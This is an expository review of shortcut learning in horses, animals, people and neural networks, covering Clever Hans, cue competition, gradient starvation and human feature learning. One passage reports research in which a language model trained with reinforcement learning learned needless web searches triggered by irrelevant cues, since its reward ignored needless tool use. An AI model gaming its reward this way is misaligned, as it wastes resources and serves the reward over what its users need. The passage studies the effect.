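# Proxy features in human and machine learning, and what comparing their errors shows

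## Proxy features, and what counts as understanding

A proxy feature predicts the right answer in the cases a learner has learned from but is not what makes the answer right. Animals, people and trained computer models all pick up such features. This often goes unnoticed because the learner keeps giving correct answers as long as the feature and the answer go together. Psychologists, teachers and machine learning researchers have each studied the problem under different names. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' body language.

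### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed a horse named Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard for free. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot and moving his head. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, told the time, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Zoologists who saw him were convinced. That September, a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and reported that the questioners gave the horse no intentional signals.

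Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist at the University of Berlin, tested Hans that October and November. As he reports in *Clever Hans* (1911), he varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner. To keep the questioner from knowing the answer, he showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see, or hung up words in an order the questioner did not know. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that a tired or sulking horse could not explain any difference between the two.

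| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

For sight, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. When the questioner stood out of view, Hans got 2 of 35 answers right. When the questioner stepped forward into view, with the blinders still on, Hans got 89% of 56 right, so the blinders themselves did him no harm. (In 11 more trials Pfungst could not decide whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he counted those separately. Earlier observers had used blinders that were too small, and some of them had concluded that the horse did not need to see anyone.)

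The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed, the head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, and Hans tapped 20; he asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials came out the same way. This seems to me the most convincing part of the work, because Hans followed the movement even when it led to the wrong answer. In the laboratory, Pfungst also played the horse himself, tapping while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually over less than a millimetre.

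Pfungst did not witness Hans's training, so his account of how Hans learned this is a reconstruction. Von Osten had spent four years teaching Hans with wooden pins, counting balls and spoken numbers, and he rewarded correct counts with bread and carrots. The pins and words kept changing, but von Osten made his small movement at the final tap every time.

People took even Hans's mistakes for a pupil's miscounting, because he was often off by one and had trouble with large numbers. Both kinds of error came from the questioner, who had moved slightly too early or too late, or whose attention had wandered during a long count.

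*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) tells a similar story about rats. The rats seemed to learn their way through a maze by slight differences in the colour of the walls, which was odd because rats have crude colour vision at best. They were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared. The story is much weaker evidence than Pfungst's trials, because it rests on a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, and doesn't include the number of animals or trials.

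### Four steps from any rule to the intended one

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules in a way that makes the horse's trick easier to describe exactly. In their example, each image shows a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A decision rule is anything that assigns "star" or "moon" to every image, and the classification narrows down the rules in four steps.

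1. All possible rules. Most are useless. "Star if there is a white pixel" is a rule, but moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training images. Some of these fit only those images and fail on fresh ones of the same kind, which is overfitting.
3. Rules that also work on fresh images of the same kind. There are at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
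4. Rules that still work when the test images differ from the training images in some systematic way. If both location and size vary freely, only shape is left of the three.

Shape is the intended feature here, the one the designer meant the learner to use. Location and pixel count are proxy features. In a shifted test, called "out-of-distribution" in the machine learning literature, the proxy no longer matches the right answer as it did in training. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a proxy feature and fails shifted tests, so it reaches the third step but is eliminated at the fourth.

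A simple three-layer network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on these images learned to classify them by location. Its accuracy fell to chance once they broke the link between location and category. They add that a convolutional network (an image-classifying network that applies the same small filters across the whole picture) could not have taken this shortcut, because of how it is built. It could still have counted white pixels, however, and a test that scrambled only location would not have exposed that, because a shifted test catches only the proxies its designers thought to break.

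### Grass and cows

The usual example in photographs is a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise it because the cows in their training photographs mostly stood on grass. Such a network can still score well on test photographs if the cows in those also mostly stand on grass.

Suppose a training set has 100 pictures, 50 of cows and 50 of camels. Of the cows, 48 stand on grass and 2 on sand. Of the camels, 47 stand on sand and 3 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right about 48 cows and 47 camels, so it scores 95%, and it will score about the same on new pictures from the same source. If every animal is given a random background instead, the rule scores about 50%. If every original background is swapped, grass for sand and sand for grass, the rule scores 5%, because it is right only about the 2 cows that were on sand and the 3 camels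 that were on grass.

For comparison, a rule that goes by the animal's shape might be wrong in 5% of pictures, whatever the background, because the animal is far away or half hidden. A mixed rule could use shape in the 60% of pictures where the animal is clear, where it is always right, and go by the grass in the other 40%.

| Rule | Similar pictures | Random backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
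| Grass | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape, with some misses | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Shape if clear, otherwise grass | 98% | 80% | 62% |

Scores on similar pictures alone don't distinguish the grass rule from the shape rule. Someone choosing by those scores would pick the mixed rule, which does best of the three on such pictures but loses 36 points when the backgrounds are reversed.

A tester learns more from which pictures a rule gets wrong than from how many. On pictures similar to the training set, the grass rule misclassifies exactly the cows on sand and the camels on grass, while the shape rule misclassifies animals that are hard to make out. But only five in a hundred pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, so a tester needs a large test or some luck to notice the pattern. A shifted test includes more of these pictures.

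The same trade-off appears in real data. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a numerical problem from summary measurements of the problem. Both algorithms only compare values to see which is lower, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order affects neither the algorithms' behavior nor the correct prediction. A model that used all the measurements reached an R² of 0.85 on ordinary test problems but only 0.23 on stretched ones (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average). A model restricted to measurements that stretching does not affect scored 0.45 on both, so it did better on the stretched problems but much worse on the ordinary ones.

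Tanaka and colleagues also define the matter formally. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and write *y* for the right answer:

- in training, the spurious part is *not* independent of *y*, given the core part;
- in use, the spurious part *is* independent of *y*, given the core part.

So in training the spurious part carries information that the core part lacks, and later it carries none. Taken literally, this definition is narrower than the idea of a proxy feature. In the star-and-moon images, shape fully determines the answer, so location adds no information even in training and would not count as spurious, yet the network relied on it. The definition does fit the cow pictures, because some animals are hard to see and the grass helps identify them.

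### What "intended" depends on

Nothing in the star-and-moon images marks shape as the feature to use. Geirhos and colleagues say that a network could not infer from the training data that shape was intended, and that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging.

Hans's rival, a mare called Rosa, was performing in a Berlin vaudeville at the time. Her exhibitor bent forward to signal her to stop tapping, so Rosa was watching a man's posture, much as Hans was. Her exhibitor intended her to use this feature, but Hans's use of it was a disaster for von Osten. Pfungst remarks that the horse knows nothing of human purposes and that only the whip would have been new to Hans in a circus.

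"Shortcut" therefore describes how a rule relates to someone's purpose. Hans was doing well by the only feedback he ever got, which was carrots. But the question is not entirely a matter of taste. Once von Osten claims that his horse can add, whether it can is a question of fact. For the two search algorithms, how they work determines which information is relevant, whatever anyone intended.

A related distinction is between performance, the score a learner gets on a test, and competence, the ability the tester wants to measure. Hans scored 90% or better when his questioner knew the answers, but he had no competence in arithmetic. He was remarkably competent at detecting movements, including ones that a circus manager had missed. Comparative psychologists have a maxim, Morgan's Canon, against crediting an animal with a higher ability when a lower one would explain its behaviour.

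A learner may also have the ability but fail the test for an unrelated reason, such as discomfort or a misread instruction. Hans did well in blinders whenever he could see the questioner. Without those results, von Osten could have blamed the blinders for the trials Hans failed.

### A working account of understanding

To understand a concept, a learner must be able to apply it, and to explain and correct uses of it, in cases unlike those they learned from. Using the intended feature instead of a shortcut is not enough. For example, a network that tells cows from camels by shape, on any background, may know nothing else about cows.

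Someone who understands prime numbers, for example, can work out that 91 is not prime and explain why (it is 7 times 13). They can predict that no even number after 2 will be prime, and spot the error in a list of primes that includes 51. They can also say what would happen if 1 counted as a prime, which is that numbers would no longer break down into primes in only one way. A pupil who thinks "prime" means "odd" is right about 16 of the 19 numbers from 2 to 20, so a short quiz could easily fail to reveal the mistake. Given only the odd numbers from 21 to 99, the same pupil is right about 17 of 40.

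These abilities usually go together in people, so when we hear a good explanation, we expect the speaker to cope with a new case. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this inference becomes unsafe with language models. On their account, many mechanisms working in parallel produce a model's answer. Some are sound and some are crude, and they may reinforce or override one another. The paper compares this to a jury that sits in relays, with each day's jurors reading the previous day's notes. The jury delivers one verdict, though no single juror grasped the whole case. A good answer may therefore come mostly from crude mechanisms, and a model may answer badly even when one of its mechanisms was sound. A model may also define a concept correctly and then misuse it, a failure called a "potemkin".

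An obvious objection is that human brains also do many things at once. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but reply that in people the abilities still occur together reliably enough for the ordinary concept of understanding to work. That is an empirical claim, and much of the contrast with machines depends on how well it holds.

Other philosophers set a stricter condition. Causal accounts, which draw on work by Judea Pearl and James Woodward among others, require the learner to grasp what depends on what well enough to say what an intervention would change. This suits diseases and engines better than prime numbers, since nothing causes 91 to be divisible by 7. Accounts of the kind Alison Hills defends require command of the reasons why something is so. They cover mathematics as well, but make it harder to credit a person with understanding if they get the unusual cases right and cannot say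 why. Other views emphasize seeing connections, or bringing many cases under one rule. The list-of-abilities account is looser than any of these, but it is useful for comparing people with machines because an experimenter can test each ability separately in both.

Testing for a list of abilities also has a weakness. Hans seemed to have several of the abilities on the list. When he made a mistake, von Osten could ask how many units off he was, and Hans would nearly always tap the correct number. Visitors saw counting, fractions, music and self-correction, and reasonably thought that such a variety of skills could not be a trick. But one movement of the questioner's head was enough to guide all of the tapping. Testing more abilities helps only if the tests also break the proxies that could serve for all of them.

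The two camps differ in emphasis on how to do that. Geirhos and colleagues want shifted tests to be standard practice. They want each test to differ clearly from the training cases, have a well-defined right answer, and be hard enough that current models struggle. Queloz and Beckmann doubt that any record of past scores is enough. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. A 95% benchmark score doesn't help her tell a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one with the same score. She also can't look up how the model did on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, and those are what she is asking about. So Queloz and Beckmann would examine the process inside the model that produces the answer. It seems right to use both methods where possible, but with people and animals that process mostly can't be examined, so the comparison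 has to rely on shifted tests.

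## How one cue shuts out another in learning

When several features predict the right answer, a learner rarely learns about all of them equally. Learning about one reduces learning about the others, which psychologists call cue competition. This is one reason a learner can miss the intended feature even when it was present throughout training. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation for cue competition in animals, and engineers were already using the same equation to train simple networks. Conditioning and machine learning therefore share some mathematics, although researchers dispute how well it describes people.

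### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

In classical conditioning, an animal repeatedly meets a signal followed by something that matters to it, and comes to react to the signal alone. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1969 experiment by Leon Kamin that went against early theories, which assumed that the two only had to occur together. One group of animals first heard a noise followed by a foot shock, several times. Then that group and a control group both received the noise and a light together, followed by the shock. When Kamin finally presented the light alone, the control animals reacted strongly but the animals first trained on the noise reacted only weakly, although both groups had met the light with the shock equally often. Kamin called this blocking, and suggested that animals learn only when something surprises them.

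Rescorla and Wagner turned surprise into a number:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

The textbook chapter *Theoretical Accounts of Classical Conditioning* explains the terms:

- ΔV is the change in one cue's strength on one trial.
- α is how noticeable the cue is and β is how intense the outcome is, each from 0 to 1. Multiplied together, they act as a learning rate.
- λ is the most strength that the outcome can support.
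- ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present on that trial.

The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. Earlier models calculated this difference separately for each cue. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Rescorla and Wagner made a small but critical change by calculating it once, from all the cues together.

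With a learning rate of 0.2 and an outcome of 1, each cue present on a trial gains 0.2 times the gap between the outcome and what the animal expects. Cue A first appears alone with the outcome, starting from zero. It gains 0.2 on the first trial, when the gap is 1, and 0.16 on the second, when the gap is 0.8. The gap shrinks by a fifth on every trial, and after ten trials A stands at 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Cue B then joins A. The animal already expects 0.89, so the gap is only 0.11 and B gains 0.02 on its first trial. Because both cues now gain a fifth of the gap, it shrinks by two fifths per trial, and after ten trials together B has reached only about 0.05.

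| Training | Final strength of B |
| --- | --- |
| B alone, 10 trials | 0.89 |
| A and B together, 10 trials | 0.50 |
| A alone for 10 trials, then A and B together for 10 | 0.05 |
| A alone for 20 trials, then A and B together for 10 | 0.006 |

B goes with the outcome on ten trials out of ten in every row.

Blocking lasts in this model only as long as A keeps predicting the outcome. Suppose that after the third row's training, the animal repeatedly gets A alone with no outcome, then A and B together with the outcome. After ten rounds, A has fallen to about 0.32 and B has risen to about 0.56, and with more rounds they approach 0 and 1. A few cases where the proxy fails can therefore let a learner pick up the intended feature if it meets them often enough, but it seldom meets them in a set of pictures where nearly every cow stands on grass.

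The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when the outcome still follows them, which counting pairings would not suggest. Suppose A and B are trained separately until each has a strength of 0.89, then presented together with the usual outcome. The animal expects 1.79 but gets 1, so both cues lose about 0.16 on the first trial. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* reports that Rescorla found this drop, known as overexpectation.

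### The same rule in network training

Consider a network with a single layer of weights. Each input *x* is 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and the network's prediction is the sum of each weight times its input, Σ*wx*. Half the squared gap, ½(λ − Σ*wx*)², measures the error. Gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The slope of the error for weight *i* is −(λ − Σ*wx*)*xᵢ*, so a step of size η down the slope is

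Δ*wᵢ* = η(λ − Σ*wx*)*xᵢ*

When a cue is present, *xᵢ* is 1, and this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with η in place of αβ. When a cue is absent, nothing changes for that cue, as in the original model. Engineers know this rule as the delta rule. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, credit its first description to Widrow and Hoff, who published it in 1960. According to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, equivalence to the Rescorla–Wagner model later became a benchmark for network models of learning.

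In a network with more layers, the factor *xᵢ* is replaced by the effect that a small change in the weight would have on the output. Every update is still multiplied by the gap between the prediction and the correct answer, so once the network predicts an example correctly, by whatever means, that example no longer changes its weights.

### Gradient starvation

Blocking requires the learner to meet one cue before the other. Networks usually train on all their features at once, so the outcome depends on which they learn faster. Under the same rule, if A has a learning rate of 0.2 and B of 0.02, and both start from zero, they settle at 0.91 and 0.09, because A gains ten times as much as B on every trial. Psychologists call this overshadowing, and Pavlov described it in 1927. Most shortcuts in networks resemble overshadowing more than blocking.

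Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. With two classes, each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability the network still assigns to the wrong answer. An example the network gets right with 99% confidence changes them a fiftieth as much as one on which it is undecided. So a feature that quickly makes the network confident leaves little training signal for features that are learned more slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and found that frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

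Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it an exact definition. Write *sᵢ* for the strength of feature *i* in the training data, and *zⱼ*\* for the network's response to feature *j* once training has finished. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*zⱼ*\* / d(*sᵢ*²) < 0

that is, if making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. They prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights, which puts it quite close to the conditioning model.

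Pezeshki and colleagues also ran a small demonstration, again with two classes, without the assumption about width. They trained a network of 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Normally it learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network used horizontal position and ignored vertical position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual remedies for overfitting made no difference.

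Their best-known experiment trains a network to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. In training, colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of cases, depending on the batch of data. In the test, it agrees in only 10%. A normally trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, raised the test score to 68.4%. A network that saw only grey digits scored 73.0%.

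This is weaker evidence of starvation than it looks, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time, while colour is right about 85% of the time in training, so a learner that preferred colour was following the better predictor. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned all the methods with access to the test conditions. A follow-up does support them. They showed both networks colour with no digit, and each scored 9.4%, so the repaired network had learned the colour cue just as thoroughly. It had also learned shape, and it followed shape when both cues were present.

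To test whether networks prefer simple features for their own sake, an experimenter has to make all the features equally predictive. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, did this with drawings in which colour, shape, size and other properties each predicted the answer perfectly. They then recombined the properties to see which one the network had used. All three kinds of network relied mainly on colour, and two used almost nothing else. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to end at a simple rule because many more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one. This would explain the unequal learning rates that the Rescorla–Wagner rule takes as given in its parameter α.

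### When the shortcut comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a task in which the true rule is hard for a network to learn and the proxy is easy. The right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is useful alone. A third input, the proxy, can be read off directly and usually matches the answer. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the proxy first, exponentially fast, and that the true rule then stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% where the proxy holds and 0% where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the proxy were absent. However, the full proof applies only if cases where the proxy fails become vanishingly rare as the problem grows. When such cases remain a fixed share of the data, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually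 learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) examines both how fast a network learns a feature and how much influence that feature has after training. In the wide networks they analyse, the error along each direction in the data shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ measures how dominant the direction is, and *t* is training time. A direction ten times as dominant is therefore learned in a tenth of the time. Shortcut features lie along the dominant directions when most training examples share them. Lim and colleagues show that, in linear networks, these features also keep more influence after training because examples within each group vary. This extra influence can persist even under the output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues, so overconfidence can't be its only cause.

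The order can also reverse during training. In coloured-digit experiments by Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, networks relied more on colour at first and more on digit shape later. Random noise in the images increased the reliance on colour, and training on smaller batches reduced it. Their theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. Under that assumption, training on the whole data set at once favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the true feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained on batches and still took the shortcut, but their theorem requires very large batches, so the two results may be compatible.

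Unlike these networks, the language model in *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chose actions. It could search the web or run Python to answer questions, and it was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, here correct final answers. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. The factual ones carried an irrelevant cue, such as an instruction to put the answer between certain tags. After training, Yang and colleagues gave the model the same maths questions with and without the cue and counted how often it searched the web. With the tag instruction, it searched on 23.4% of the harder maths questions, against 1.7% without. A different cue, a label resembling a web index entry, raised searches on school-level maths from 0.9% to 40.1%.

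They also varied how reliably the tag instruction went with search in training:

| Cue-bearing training questions that went with search | Extra searches, harder maths | Extra searches, school maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The drop between 80% and 70% is striking, and an error-correcting rule with fixed learning rates would not predict a step. But each row is a single training run of one small model (7 billion parameters) with one cue, so the exact position of the threshold is uncertain. The reason the model learned the habit is clearer. Training did not penalize a needless search as long as the answer was right, and the habit disappeared when Yang and colleagues added a penalty for needless tool calls.

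Equally predictive cues had different effects. Cues that looked like programming code, attached to the same factual questions, produced at most 3.5 points of extra searching. Associations from the model's earlier training affected which cues it learned to use. The Rescorla–Wagner rule could represent these associations only as a larger or smaller α. People's existing beliefs similarly affect which cues they learn to use.

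### Blocking in people

In 1984, Anthony Dickinson, David Shanks and John Evenden reported blocking in people, using a computer game. Players fired shells at tanks crossing a minefield and then judged how effective the shells were. Players who had first watched the mines alone destroy tanks gave the shells lower ratings. The mines correspond to Kamin's noise and the shells to his light. Many psychologists took the result as a sign that people judge causes by the same kind of association that animals form.

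But a player could also have reasoned that if mines destroy tanks at the same rate with or without shells, the shells do nothing. This inference assumes that two working causes together would have a larger effect than one. Chris Mitchell and Peter Lovibond tested the role of this assumption in 2002 with mild electric shocks, measuring how much people sweated at each signal. They told some participants that two shock-producing signals together would bring a stronger shock. Blocking appeared only in these participants.

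In 2002, Jan De Houwer, Tom Beckers and Steven Glautier varied the scale on which the outcome was measured. In their task the outcome had a strength of 10, whether one cue appeared or two. The scale ended at 10 for some participants and at 20 for others. When the maximum is 10, a second cue can't raise the outcome any further, so participants can't tell whether it has an effect. With a maximum of 20, the lack of an increase shows that the second cue has no effect. Blocking was stronger with the longer scale.

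Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond built a general theory on such findings in 2009. In this propositional account, people learn by forming statements that can be true or false, such as "shells destroy tanks", and reasoning from them along with their other beliefs, rather than by forming links that strengthen gradually over trials. People should then have to notice a relation to learn it. The evidence on learned likes and dislikes mostly agrees, since experimenters who hide the pairings from awareness, or distract people during them, have largely failed to change what people like.

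People may not be the only animals sensitive to how causes combine, though. Experimenters have reported weaker blocking in rats that first learned that two signals together bring no more of the outcome than one alone. Either rats reason about causes, as some psychologists have proposed, or a simpler process can produce the same effect.

### Fifteen failures to find it

Maes and colleagues found blocking hard to reproduce in 15 experiments on mice and rats, run in laboratories in Leuven and Los Angeles. They wanted a dependable procedure for studying blocking and had expected no trouble finding one. Their control animals learned about a different cue in the first phase, whereas Kamin's received no shocks in that phase, so a difference between his groups in familiarity with shock could alone have produced his result.

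None of the 15 blocking experiments reported by Maes and colleagues gave a statistically significant effect. The combined data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was (a Bayes factor of 0.13). The last experiment followed another team's published procedure step by step with 60 animals, and the two groups responded identically to the blocked cue. A day of extra training showed that the animals could learn about that cue. Maes and colleagues can't have selected only the null results, because the 15 experiments include every animal study of blocking that the senior researcher had run or supervised since 2004, apart from two early failures with missing records. They don't deny that blocking exists, but they conclude that it depends heavily on details of procedure and that nobody knows which details matter.

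Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that existing theory does identify one such detail, which is whether the two cues reach the same sense. Two sounds may be too alike for the rule to treat them as separate cues. *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* notes that 10 of the 15 experiments used cues from one sense, but the other five did not. The four mouse experiments paired lights with tones, as Kamin had, and also failed to show blocking, although they had only about a dozen animals per group. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) raises further complaints, including the repeated test trials and the reliance on a single kind of control group.

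### How much of the shared equation is left

The two rules are algebraically identical, so no experiment can disprove their equivalence. But they fail to explain some experimental results on how animals and people learn.

The redundancy effect is one finding that conflicts with the rule. Suppose A brings the outcome both alone and together with X, so that X is a blocked cue. Suppose also that B and Y together bring the outcome, while C and Y together do not. With enough training and equal learning rates, the rule gives X a strength of 0 and Y a strength of one third, yet both people and rats respond more to X than to Y. *The fate of redundant cues* points out that the obvious fix, adjusting the learning rates for trials with and without the outcome, conflicts with another well-established finding, and cites an experiment in which people showed both effects at once. The rule also predicts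 that overshadowing is permanent, but Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) note that it fades with longer training in one conditioning procedure.

The experiments on people point to a more basic limit. The rule always adds the effects of cues together, in the sum ΣV, but people do so only when they believe that the effects add, and a sentence of instruction can be enough to change that belief. So the rule may describe fairly well what people conclude when they think that causes add, without describing how they reach that conclusion. Dawson, in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, finds a similar gap even between the rule and a simple network. The two are formally equivalent, but differences in procedure lead them to predict different outcomes for some experiments.

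The case is much stronger for networks, because engineers wrote the equation into the training program, whereas for people and animals it is a hypothesis about how they learn. A more modest claim does carry over to people and animals, that a learner who already predicts the outcome has less reason to learn other cues. This applies to reasoners as well as networks, though either may still learn them.

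### When a few cues are enough

Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that ignoring cues can also be a good strategy. One of their examples is a rule called take-the-best. Someone using it to judge which of two cities is larger compares facts about them one at a time, such as whether each is a capital or has a major football team. They start with the kind of fact that has most often identified the larger city, continue in that order until they reach a fact on which the cities differ, and decide by that fact alone.

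Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a comparison of multiple regression and take-the-best on 20 real prediction problems. Regression, which weighs all the cues, used 7.7 on average, while take-the-best used 2.4. On the data used to set up the rules, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression's accuracy fell to 68%, and take-the-best's only to 71%.

The explanation is a trade-off between two sources of error:

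expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Regression estimates a weight for every cue, and those estimates vary a lot when there is little data. Take-the-best only ranks the cues. This gives it more bias but less variance, which can make it more accurate than regression when samples are small.

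Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love challenged this conclusion in 2018. They built a family of models ranging from ordinary regression to simple heuristics, which differed in how strongly a prior assumption constrained the cue weights. In their simulations, the best models were between these extremes, using every cue but letting the prior limit how much the data influenced the weights. These results suggest that take-the-best beats ordinary regression because regression's weights are unconstrained, and that discarding cues is a crude way to constrain them.

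Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show how penalising large weights can affect a model when the test cases differ from the training cases. In their set-up, the answer depends only on a core feature, and a proxy is correlated with that feature. Plain regression with ample data gives the proxy no weight on average. Adding the penalty improves accuracy on ordinary test cases, but it also shrinks the weight on the core feature, and the proxy gains weight that partly makes up for the loss. They prove that at the penalty that gives the best ordinary accuracy, reliance on the proxy is still rising as the penalty increases. Their example is a boat against a blue background. A model with the best penalty for such pictures will lean towards "boat" when shown a truck against the same blue.

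## Which visual features people and networks pick up

Cue competition explains why a learner with one good feature tends to neglect the others, but not which feature the learner picks up first. In vision, people and networks differ a good deal on this. A fair comparison is hard because the two normally learn from very different pictures, so Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, invented new categories and taught them to both.

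### The same five categories for both

Each picture showed a figure made of 30 to 55 small coloured patches. The patches formed five bars, and the arrangement of the bars was the figure's shape. Each of the five categories had its own shape. It also had a second feature, which depended on the experiment:

- a patch of a certain colour at a certain place;
- one bar of a certain colour;
- a certain average patch size;
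- one colour for the whole figure.

Other details varied at random, so that they couldn't give the category away. People saw each training picture for one second, chose a category and then learned the right answer. Each task had 25 participants, who went through 300 training pictures in five blocks. After every block they classified 40 new pictures without feedback, ten of each of these kinds:

- Both: shape and second feature went together as in training.
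- Conflict: the shape came from one category and the second feature from another.
- Shape: the shape was there, but the second feature gave no information.
- Non-shape: the second feature was there, but the bars lay scattered.

Malhotra and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the shape, except on Non-shape pictures, where it had to match the second feature. Together, the four scores show which features a learner used.

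| Learner uses | Both | Conflict | Shape | Non-shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
| Both features | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

Pure guessing gives 20%.

The main network was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. It had already learned to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and then trained on 2,000 pictures from each new task. Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what an ideal learner with no preferences would conclude from the training pictures, and found that it would use both features in every task.

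In the first round, both features predicted the category every time. People scored between 70% and 89% on the Both pictures. In the patch, bar and patch-size tasks, they scored about as well on Conflict and Shape pictures, but only 20% to 24% on Non-shape ones. They had learned the shape and, as far as the test could detect, nothing about the other feature. The network did well on Non-shape pictures but scored at or below chance on Conflict ones. It had learned something about shape in these three tasks, but it used the other feature when the two disagreed.

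In the second round, Malhotra and colleagues gave only 80% of training pictures a meaningful shape, while the second feature was still right every time. Shape was now the proxy feature, but people followed it. Their Non-shape scores in the same three tasks were 18% to 24%, again at chance. Someone who uses shape when it is meaningful and guesses the rest gets about 84% of the training pictures right (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which may be accurate enough that people don't look for another feature. Nobody showed signs of switching from one feature to the other. The network, by contrast, relied almost entirely on the second feature, and two older convolutional networks behaved similarly.

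The colour of the whole figure was the exception. In the first round, 12 people went mainly by shape and 13 by colour, and almost nobody used both. Averaging their scores made it look as if people used the two together. In the second round, 7 went mainly by shape and 18 by colour. People may have moved towards colour, the better predictor, but with groups of 25 the change could easily be due to chance.

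### Missing a feature with nothing in its way

Competition from shape doesn't fully explain these failures. In a further experiment, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape and left a single useful feature, with ten people learning each one. The network learned all four features. In the test, people scored 98.67% on the colour of the whole figure and 52.40% on average patch size. They failed to learn the bar colour or the patch location, scoring 21.47% and 17.47%.

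Malhotra and colleagues told a new set of participants what to look for, highlighted it in two examples, tripled the viewing time and raised the bonus. Scores for bar colour and patch location still stayed at chance, so the difficulty was not just in finding the right feature. Eyesight wasn't the obstacle either, because people in a pilot who saw a highlighted patch and then a blank screen could point to the same place in another picture, typically missing by only a quarter of a patch's width.

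Malhotra and colleagues favour an explanation based on memory. To learn which bar colour marks a category, a person has to remember five colours, compare them with those in earlier figures from the same category and rule out any that don't recur, while doing the same for four other categories. Networks don't have this memory limit, and can even learn to sort pictures of random static into 1,000 arbitrary classes.

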